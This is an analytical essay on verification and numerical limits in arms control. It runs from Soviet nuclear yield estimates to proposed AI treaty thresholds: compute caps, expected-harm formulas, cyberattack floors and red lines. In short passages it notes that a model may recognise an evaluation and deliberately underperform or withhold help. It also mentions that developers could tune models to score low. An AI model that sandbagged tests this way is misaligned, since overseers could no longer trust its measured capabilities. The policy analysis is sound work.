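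The seismologists' reply did not remove every estimate above the 150-kiloton limit. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's estimates for the largest Kazakh tests averaged about 175 kilotons. They thought errors in the formula or differences in the rock could explain the excess. Sykes later found that the bias varied within Shagan River, so a given P-wave magnitude meant a yield about 1.5 times larger in the northeast than in the southwest. Estimates that corrected for this and added a second kind of wave still put five tests up to mid-1988 above the limit, at between 157 and 170 kilotons.

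Sykes concluded that all the tests were consistent with the treaty, but that the method could not reliably detect an excess of 10% or less. Estimates for a single test could also change. In the 1980s, Sykes and his colleagues estimated the yield of the 27 October 1984 test at 140 kilotons, but in his 1991 report he estimated it at 170.

### A test at exactly 150 kilotons

Congress asked its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, how well the United States could measure Soviet nuclear tests. The agency's report, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), separated random error from *systematic error*, which pushes every reading in the same direction. A wrong figure for the bias, for example, causes systematic error.

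The agency expressed the total uncertainty as a factor. If the factor is 2, the true yield will lie between half and twice the estimate 95 times in 100. The agency found that seismologists could estimate yields more precisely than the usual official factor of 2 implied.

| Method | Factor | 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test | Half of the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| P waves alone, as officially described | 2 | 75 to 300 | 118 to 191 |
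| Several kinds of wave combined | about 1.5 | 100 to 225 | 130 to 173 |
| The same, at a calibrated site | 1.3 | 115 to 195 | 138 to 164 |

With any of these methods, about half the readings of a test at exactly 150 kilotons will be above 150, so an estimate above the limit isn't enough to prove a violation. If a country carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons and its rival's measurements had an uncertainty factor of 2, there would be a 92% chance of at least one reading of 225 or more. With a factor of 1.3, the chance would be about 2%.

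About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit by some methods. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. The agency concluded that the pattern was consistent with a country observing the limit.

Pentagon witnesses had told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. That was possible, but a 300-kiloton test has only about a 1 in 40 chance of reading 150 or less. The chance of three such readings in a row is about 1 in 64,000, and each test would be just as likely to read above 600 as below 150. A government planning to cheat can't choose which way random error will go, so it can't safely cheat within the range of uncertainty.

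Systematic error is different because it shifts every estimate in the same direction. If Washington had subtracted too much for the bias, every Soviet test would have looked smaller than it was, and Moscow could have exploited the error if it had known about it. The agency therefore thought that calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known yield would improve the estimates more than anything else.

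It also considered what reading should count as a breach, and compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit. Police enforcing a 55 mph limit don't stop a driver whose radar reading is 58.7, but they do stop one at 65. By that standard, an estimate would have to reach 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone concluded that a violation had probably occurred. English police left a similar gap above the breath-alcohol limit.

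The standard for adequate measurement changed with the politics. In 1974 American officials accepted an uncertainty factor of 2, or about 2.5 in current statistical terms. The Reagan administration wanted 1.3, the same figure it claimed for the new measuring system it was promoting.

### Slight, unintended breaches

Bomb designers also can't predict a yield exactly, so a government could aim for 145 kilotons and get 155. The two sides had discussed this, and the papers sent to the Senate in 1976 included an understanding that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not violate the treaty. Such a breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

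Van der Vink and Paine report that people called this the "whoops" clause. It covers mistakes by the country testing the bomb, not errors in the other country's measurements, and it gives no figure for "slight". A country could abuse it by deliberately exceeding the limit once a year and calling it an accident. The Office of Technology Assessment's answer was to choose a limit that a country would gain little military advantage by slightly exceeding. With the limit at 150 kilotons, a 160-kiloton test taught a weapons designer hardly anything more than a test at the limit.

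### Measuring each other's tests

The treaty already contained a partial solution to the bias problem. Its protocol required each country to give the other the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct part of its sites, along with data on the rock. But the exchange would begin only after ratification, and the Senate hesitated to approve the treaty because of the same uncertainty about Soviet yields that the data would have reduced. The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

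A private American environmental organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, acted sooner. In 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic stations around the Kazakh site. The Soviets also set off chemical explosions of known size nearby to help calibrate the site.

The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, a system that inspectors would use at the test site. They lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. CORRTEX was supposed to be accurate to a factor of 1.3 above 50 kilotons, but an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable could shift the result by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment found that seismic methods would do as well once the site was calibrated, and suggested using CORRTEX on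 a few tests to calibrate the seismic stations.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its own test site. CORRTEX reportedly measured the first, in Nevada on 17 August, at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. American officials insisted that the test had complied. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. Washington had called this kind of instrument inadequate. Both readings were within the expected error of a legal test.

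For the second test, in Kazakhstan on 14 September, the *New York Times* reported on-site measurements of 115 kilotons by the Americans and 122 by the Soviet team. Sykes and a colleague found that the seismic formulas gave a yield consistent with these measurements. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, a survey of the subject, concludes that the two experiments confirmed the bias and that earlier estimates of its size had been about right. Neither government has published the official yields, so this conclusion assumes that both tests fell in the agreed range of 100 to 150 kilotons. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many older tests, and Sykes's formula fitted them closely, even when he calculated it without those tests.

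The two governments then wrote a new protocol. For tests of 50 kilotons or more, it let each side take measurements close to the other's explosion and record it at three named seismic stations inside the other's territory. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force that December with the limit still at 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union had held its last test on 24 October, so the Americans never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules, which they had demanded for years.

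Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban in the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one, and that the dispute was never mainly about measurement. They quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that some officials valued CORRTEX because it was useless for policing a total ban and time spent on it would hold off demands for one. Neither van der Vink nor Paine was a neutral observer, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council. But Gaffney had served in the Reagan administration, and without their explanation it is hard to see why the United States turned down a network of seismic stations inside the Soviet Union while complaining that it lacked data from there.

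### The quarrel that helped to end earlier talks

A similar argument had contributed to the failure of talks on banning all nuclear tests, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in Geneva in October 1958, thirty years before the joint experiments. The three countries wanted to know how many earthquakes a year would be as strong as an explosion of a given yield, because someone might have to investigate each one as a possible secret test. The answer depended on the formula linking magnitude to yield.

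The first formula, known as the Rainier law, was based on chemical explosions and a single underground nuclear test in Nevada. Further American tests suggested it was wrong. If a bomb of a given size made a weaker signal than the formula predicted, many more earthquakes would look like bombs, and a ban would need many more inspections. According to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, disagreement over the formula was one reason the governments abandoned the talks. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

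The 1974 treaty survived a similar dispute, partly because the two governments had already agreed on its limit of 150 kilotons. In Geneva, the formula affected how intrusive the ban would be, so the two sides could not settle the terms without settling the science. After 1974, each government knew the yields of its own bombs and could keep to the limit while disputing the other's yields. The stakes were also lower, since both had already tested their biggest new warheads.

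### From rock to software

AI testers also face both random and systematic error, and joint calibration would help with the second. If two governments' laboratories score the same model at 62 and 57, on either side of a limit of 60, both laboratories could test ten older models that neither government cares about. If the first laboratory's scores are consistently about 5 points higher, the gap is a bias that the governments can correct for. If the gap ranges from 15 points in one direction to 10 in the other, a single score near the limit can't prove much. The laboratories would probably need to repeat this for each dangerous skill and each new kind of model, since even a single Soviet test site needed three versions of the formula.

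Governments should start calibrating their tests before a treaty depends on them. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty put off the exchange of data until ratification, which delayed calibration by more than a decade. Two governments could calibrate their tests on old models now, without agreeing on any limit.

An AI agreement would also need a threshold for accusations that is higher than the limit itself, and a rule for honest mistakes, since developers can't predict exactly how capable a model will be before they train it. A slight excess matters more with AI, though, because a model over the limit still exists afterwards and people can copy it, while a 160-kiloton nuclear test was over in a moment. The parties would have to say what the developer must do with such a model.

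Testers have an advantage over seismologists because they can run a model again, whereas each bomb exploded only once. But analysts could judge the Soviet Union on a pattern of more than 200 tests, while only a few AI models a year are likely to come near a limit.

The comparison with nuclear testing fails in other ways. A model may detect an evaluation and underperform, whereas rock behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A model's score can also rise as people learn to elicit more from it, while an explosion's yield is fixed. And a developer can train and use a model without anyone outside the company noticing, but instruments around the world detected any explosion near 150 kilotons.

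Seismologists could calibrate their estimates of a nuclear explosion's yield against analysis of its radioactive debris, which is accurate to within about 10%. Testers have no equivalent for AI capability, and this may be the hardest difference to overcome. Even if two laboratories calibrate their scores until they agree, both may still underestimate what the model can do.

Random error would also deter AI developers less than it deterred bomb testers. A government that tested above 150 kilotons could not know in advance how large other countries would estimate the explosion to be. A developer who has the official test can run it privately many times, learn how the scores vary and submit whichever version of the model scores lowest. Inspectors could restore some of the uncertainty that deterred bomb testers by keeping the tasks secret until the day of the test and choosing which version of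 the model to test.

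## Numbers proposed for an AI agreement

Testers can measure an AI model's capability only after its developer has trained it, and by then someone may be able to copy it. The most detailed draft of an AI treaty avoids this problem by limiting the training itself. Other researchers propose basing the limit on the harm a model is likely to do, or on how much AI has sped up AI research. Some campaigners want governments to agree on prohibitions in words before they set numbers.

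### A cap on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades.

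| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would stop developers from repeating training runs of a size they have already completed. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would leave those models in use, since anyone can download many of them, but would limit further training of them. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent because it made navies scrap existing ships.

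Scher and colleagues set the numbers low for two reasons. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. Developers also keep finding better methods, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in a few years will be more capable than one trained with the same amount today. The low numbers are therefore a safety margin, but nobody knows how large. Scher and colleagues say to treat the figures "only as guesses". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft that If Anyone Builds It published alongside a book on the same danger, gives the same FLOP figures with the same warning.

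Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Compute is the best available stand-in because a developer can estimate it in advance and a large training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and watch. Their proposal would let anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Those chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone cheating with one small cluster would make slow progress.

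A FLOP limit needs a counting rule, as warhead limits did, because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. The draft counts the number of operations a developer performs or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. For example, 10²⁴ operations count as 10²⁴ if performed in 8-bit arithmetic and as 2 × 10²⁴ if performed in 32-bit arithmetic.

The main objection to a compute limit is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years of negotiation, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would match one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. After a little over four years, a run just below 10²², which needs no approval, would match a run at the limit today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design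 behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate.

Scher and colleagues would also have states ban work on better training methods for general AI and allow monitored training to use only methods on an approved list. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Checking on researchers is much harder than counting chips, so the best reason for a compute limit, that it is easy to check, doesn't apply to the research ban. The limit still needs the ban, because better training methods would otherwise allow more capable AI with the same compute.

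The draft also counts only operations that change a model. It doesn't count the compute used to run the finished model, although Folkerts and colleagues found in simulated cyberattacks that using more compute per attempt can greatly improve results. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but say the agreement would probably be sufficient if states adopted it soon. They also say that controls on training are no longer enough once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm when run. Their case therefore gets weaker with each stronger model that developers finish before a treaty exists.

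### The European Union's line

The EU's AI Act already applies one compute threshold in 27 countries. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer may still sell the model but must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

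The EU's threshold is ten times the ban threshold in the treaty draft. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump has since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The three numbers are successive powers of ten, and each tenfold step equals about two years of algorithmic progress. The EU's members could settle on one number because they had already given shared institutions the power to make and enforce law. The United States and China have no such institutions, so the EU threshold is better evidence that regulators can use a compute threshold than that rival states can agree on one.

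The Act requires the Commission to amend the number when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms let developers build the same model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the number. But better hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more ordinary models exceed the number, which is a reason to raise it. A regulator who raises it to exclude ordinary models will also exclude some models that are just as capable as those above it but were trained with less compute.

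The Commission has not yet changed the compute threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and put off work on the other criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to changing it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the official text of 27 July.

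The EU AI Act partly addresses the problem of efficient models by letting the Commission classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. The threshold is then a simple first filter, and people who have examined the model make the harder judgement. This arrangement suits a regulator that can demand access to a company. Two rival governments would have to agree on that judgement for each model, which they had hoped to avoid by choosing a number.

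### Expected harm

A FLOP count also ignores who can use a model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that limits on misuse should start from expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They apply this to ten kinds of cybercrime. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, and $4 million in harm from each success, which comes to $100 billion a year. They then assume that a model as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The 60% comes from Folkerts and colleagues' simulated 32-step attack on a company, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten tries.

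Across all ten kinds of crime, the extra harm depends mostly on how the company releases the model.

| Release | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.3 billion |
| Company staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a benchmark, a figure from California's 2025 AI safety law. To get below it, a company would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of what open online access allows. Unlike a limit on capability alone, this approach gives credit for safeguards. It also lets a legislature debate how much harm to accept, as radiation regulators did, before anyone argues about test scores.

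The inputs to this calculation are weak. The estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime has a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues adjusted their figures for the ten kinds of crime to add up to that total, and the multipliers for each kind of release are their own assumptions. When they estimated the success rate of a network attack by multiplying the odds of success at each stage, they got about 8% instead of 60%, which would lower the extra harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. The California benchmark is also a rough match, because it applies to a single incident and their figure is a yearly total.

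They reply that their main conclusion still holds. Even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, open online access to such a model would add $13.6 billion. They also left out the help AI gives to defenders, but allowing for a 75% reduction in the most common crimes still leaves $30.7 billion.

Taken literally, the calculation in this reply would require governments to withdraw models that companies were selling to the public in 2025. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and ordinary malware. By the same figures, a model that never completes the network attack would still add about $49.9 billion, fifty times the benchmark. The formula is useful for comparing ways of releasing a model, but it doesn't identify the point at which AI hacking became a new kind of danger.

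### A floor for cyberattacks, and none for biology

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum for hacking, which they call a floor. Every company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the tools, the number of tries and a budget of 100 million tokens in advance. The floor is based on capability, not on the dollar figures, so it would still apply if the harm estimates turned out to be wrong.

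They chose zero partly because, as Schelling's point about stopping places suggests, it is easier to defend than 5%. Zero also matches a real change, since no model released before 2026 had completed the attack. In April of that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten tries and Mythos Preview in six. The UK's AI Security Institute had first reported three for Mythos Preview, so even a simple count of successes can change.

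Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the method they name, Clopper–Pearson, a single success in any number of tries meets that condition. One success in ten, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. In practice the floor is therefore one completion, and a model's chance of crossing it depends on the number of tries. A model that truly succeeds 5% of the time would cross the floor in 40% of ten-try tests and 92% of fifty-try tests. Two governments would need to negotiate the number of tries as carefully as the limit.

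Models have already passed this floor too. Anterola and colleagues sketch higher floors, for finding unknown flaws in real software and for breaking into well-defended targets unaided, but they don't set the trigger scores that negotiators would now need.

They found too little evidence to propose any floor for biological weapons. Records of real cybercrime can inform all three terms in the formula, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened, so nobody can observe how many people try, how often they succeed or how much harm follows. Experts can estimate these figures, but no one can check the estimates against outcomes.

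Tests don't fill the gap, because no existing test combines room for higher scores, independent confirmation and coverage of a whole attack. Models already get close to the top scores on written questions about planning, and the best models score about 52% on a leading test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for human experts. But an attacker must succeed at every stage, so even perfect help with planning can't raise the overall chance of success above the chance of completing the hardest practical step.

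Anthropic's trials, which compare people working with and without a model, come closest to a full test. The company treated a doubling of people's scores as a signal for concern. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but testers judged the next model slightly less helpful. Without confidence intervals, nobody can tell whether those differences are real, and the newer model may have recognised the trial and given less help.

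Anterola and colleagues describe the biological result as a diagnosis that identifies what governments should fund, chiefly expert estimates of how much AI helps at the practical stages. That is a fair defence of the method, but a government worried about biological weapons this year would still have no number to propose in the talks.

### How fast AI research speeds up

AI that automates AI research could cause harm in more than one way, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of AI progress instead of estimating harm. The concern is that models will improve their successors faster than people can understand or control them. The paper's proposed limit is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months.

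The proposed number comes from AI companies' thresholds. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 pace of AI progress, sustained for "several months". Anthropic's is double the normal pace over a year. Doubling the pace for 12 months yields 12 months of extra progress, and so does a fivefold pace for three months, because (5 − 1) × 3 is also 12. Google DeepMind's threshold requires only that progress accelerate "substantially", which is consistent with either.

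The calculation has three steps. Testers first score each of a company's leading models on an index that combines many benchmarks, such as one kept by the research group Epoch AI. They then draw a baseline through the company's scores in a fixed past period. Finally they compare the latest rise with that baseline:

speed = (new score − earlier score) ÷ time between the two releases

The past period used as the baseline has to stay fixed. If testers updated it each year, steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and a company could reach many times its original pace without ever departing from the trend.

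For example, the score of Anthropic's models rose from 122 to 138 in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a baseline of 16.4 points a year. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and 134 days later Mythos Preview scored 161, a pace of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the baseline, well below the limit of five times. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

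The result depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 8.7 points a year, the same model would have crossed the threshold. Governments would probably argue over the baseline, as they did over the base year for sulphur cuts. METR's time horizons give a lower reading. They have recently been doubling nearly twice as fast as they did from 2019 to 2025, which is close to Anthropic's threshold and far from OpenAI's.

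Critics can object that a jump in scores doesn't prove AI caused it, because a company may have bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether spending on chips also jumped, and add that faster progress is worrying whatever its cause. Companies also cross the limit late. People and older models produced the rise in a new model's score, so by the time a company crosses the limit, it already has a better model to speed up the next one. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay because they want a minimum that no company could reasonably refuse.

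The larger weakness of this limit for an agreement between states is that it restricts the speed of progress but not the level of capability. A company advancing at 4.9 times its old pace would make almost five years of progress every year without ever exceeding the limit. A company that was behind might exceed it by catching up, even with a model less capable than its rival's. China would have good reason to object to that if its companies were behind. Anterola and colleagues mention a baseline for the whole industry as an alternative, which would help but would not cap how capable models become.

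### Red lines in words

Some scientists have tried to agree on what AI must never do and leave the measurement for later. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing issued a statement with five "red lines", each of which leaves something for testers to settle. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) summarises them.

| No AI system should | What testers would have to settle |
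|---|---|
| Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | How often it must succeed, and what counts as help |
| Take actions that "unduly" increase its power | How much is undue |
| "Substantially" increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | How much help, and for whom |
| Carry out cyberattacks alone that cause "serious financial losses" | How much money |
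| "Consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about the other lines | How often |

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, the United States and China had announced no such agreement.

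Some treaties set no numerical limit. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite, bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power. This works because a weapon's design usually reveals its purpose. A general-purpose AI model has no single purpose. For example, it can use the same skill to find software flaws for a defender or an attacker.

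Most of the Beijing red lines concern what a system is able to do, so they leave a number to be set later, when somebody must test the system and choose a passing score. The line on cyberattacks, for example, needs a threshold for damage in money and a test showing that a model could cause that much. A ban on specific acts comes closer to avoiding numbers altogether. Inspectors could check a company's records to see whether it let a model train its successor without a person's approval.

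Supporters can fairly reply that governments often agree on a number by postponing it first. Governments took 18 years to turn the climate convention's word "dangerous" into a formal goal of 2°C, but the word gave them a shared purpose and a reason to commission the science. They could use the Beijing wording in the same way, to decide which AI tests to build together. They don't have 18 years, though, if measured capability keeps doubling every few months. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that helped to organise the Global Call, has already begun working on numbers. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who works there, proposed the project that became Anterola and colleagues' paper.

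### What experts preferred

In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements about AI thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers.

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
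| Conflicts of interest can affect how people set them | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be the same internationally | 1.14 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| There should be red lines | 1.01 |
| There should be compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

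The experts liked compute least, although it is the only one of these measures for which EU law sets a number. They agreed more readily (0.68) that compute could be used to pick out models for closer study, which is roughly how the EU uses it. People in private companies tended to reject even that, averaging −0.17 against 0.79 for everyone else. Compute thresholds mostly affect companies, so self-interest may explain some of the gap.

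Support for risk thresholds was also qualified. The experts agreed that reliable ways to estimate risk don't exist (1.23), and were evenly balanced on whether passing a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00). They agreed only moderately that thresholds should be numerical (0.62), and nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed.

The survey is a limited guide to what states might accept. About 61% of respondents lived in the United States, Britain or France, so it is weak evidence about Chinese opinion. Its questions took thresholds for granted, though some respondents doubted in their comments that thresholds were a good idea. The survey is also two years old and predates all the test results behind the cyber floor.

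### Thresholds that companies wrote for themselves

The companies' own documents lend some support to the experts' distrust of thresholds set by companies. Anterola and colleagues compared the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as of mid-2026. All three companies state roughly what level of AI ability would make them add safeguards, but they use very different words for the same danger.

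| Company | Hacking | Biological weapons, lower level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks | Meaningful help to "novice" actors in creating known threats |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The same scale of harm, by "low to medium resourced actors" |
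| Anthropic | No threshold since February 2026 | Significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds" |

OpenAI's hacking threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies agreed on its test results. The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures help with hacking against a world without generative AI.

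In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic described worrying hacking abilities, such as finding new chains of software flaws, but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" for hacking, added safeguards and limited some uses to trusted customers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability, but its policy had no hacking threshold that required this.

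The company has rewritten other thresholds as well. Up to version 3.0, it measured the speed-up in AI research against progress from 2018 to 2024. By version 3.2, in April 2026, it measured the speed-up against the progress it would expect without much help from AI, which nobody can observe. It also stopped naming in advance the tests that would show a model had crossed its biological thresholds. In April 2026 it said that the wording of its higher biological threshold, read literally, would cover "many models already", and that it would probably revise the text.

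Companies can have good reasons to rewrite a threshold, and Anthropic's main reason is believable. Anthropic wrote its biological threshold before anyone had tested models like the current ones, and the wording turned out not to describe the danger the company had in mind. Companies have also sometimes been cautious. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having crossed its biological threshold without definitive evidence and applied the stricter safeguards, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4.

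Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold to correct it or for its own convenience when the same company wrote the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether to release the model. California's law does little about this because it penalises a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. A company that removes a threshold therefore has fewer commitments to break.

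## Rules for changing the number

AI companies can change their own thresholds whenever they like, but an agreement between states needs a *revision rule* specifying who may change the number, when and by what vote. For AI, this rule could matter as much as the number itself, because the usual measures drift within months as training methods and elicitation improve.

### How long a deal should bind

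States that want to cooperate must first agree on one of many possible deals and then stop each other from cheating on it. James Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that when states expect a long future together, cheating is easier to deter but agreement is harder to reach. A state that cheats on a lasting deal loses years of cooperation, but each state also has more reason to hold out for better terms because it will have to live with them for longer.

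In Fearon's model, two states each hold out for the better of two deals until one concedes. Let *x* be the yearly value to a state of the better deal, *y* the yearly value of the worse one, *c* the yearly cost of having no deal, and *r* the rate at which states discount the future. In the simplest case, where the two states are alike, each concedes at a yearly rate of

*r*(*y* + *c*) / (*x* − *y*)

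Suppose a deal is worth $100 billion a year, with $60 billion going to one state and $40 billion to the other, and having no deal brings nothing. Each state then concedes at a rate of 2*r*. If the states expect the deal to last about two years, *r* is roughly 0.5, and one of them concedes after six months on average. If they expect it to last twenty years, *r* is roughly 0.05, and the average wait is five years.

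Fearon's evidence comes from negotiations in which disagreement over terms was a bigger obstacle than fear of cheating. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the US president's authority to negotiate was about to run out. By the time of the SALT I talks, satellites had largely solved the problem of monitoring, and the main obstacles were which missiles to count and how many each side could keep. Fearon also reads the early Cold War arms race as a standoff over terms. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output for ever, and called the American advantage "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished".

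This evidence is only suggestive, because Fearon could not measure how heavily governments discount the future and instead compared broad groups of cases. Border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement should last indefinitely, often drag on for years, while governments quickly agree on short-term matters such as intervening in currency markets. He acknowledged that this comparison leaves out talks that states never seriously began because nobody could have enforced the result. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested a related model in an experiment and found that a higher chance of playing again led to worse outcomes when the players' bargaining strength shifted over time. Bargaining strength between AI powers could also shift quickly.

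In a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations, just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones had an end date, according to the political scientist Barbara Koremenos in *The Continent of International Law* (2016). She argues that states limit how long treaties last because they don't know who will gain most from a deal. A fixed term lets them sign now, see how the deal works and renegotiate. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), which also used a random sample, Koremenos found that end dates were more common where uncertainty was greater and where states were more averse to risk, as she predicted.

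Her sample contains only signed treaties, so it can show that a fixed term suits uncertain conditions but not how often one secured a deal that would otherwise have failed. In Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), renegotiation is less valuable when outcomes are noisy, because the parties can't tell what effect the agreement has had. If two governments could not agree on whether a limit had made AI safer, they would reach the end of the term knowing little more than when they signed.

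The American and Soviet drafts of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, had no end date. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* describes how American allies objected, partly because they feared falling behind in nuclear technology. Switzerland called the field too "rapid and unpredictable" for such a commitment, and an Italian delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset". Germany wanted a term of five to ten years. The agreed term was 25 years, which one historian of the talks attributes to the nuclear age being about that old at the time.

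When the term ended in 1995, the European allies no longer objected to a permanent treaty. Developing countries that wanted more nuclear disarmament first did object, and they saw the expiry date as a way to press for it. The parties still extended the treaty indefinitely, by a decision that needed only a majority. An end date thus gives bargaining power to the states that still have demands when it arrives, and these may not be the states that asked for the end date.

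### The ozone treaty

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier but had not yet established its cause. The United States wanted to eliminate almost all CFCs, the European Community wanted little more than a freeze, and they settled on a 50% cut.

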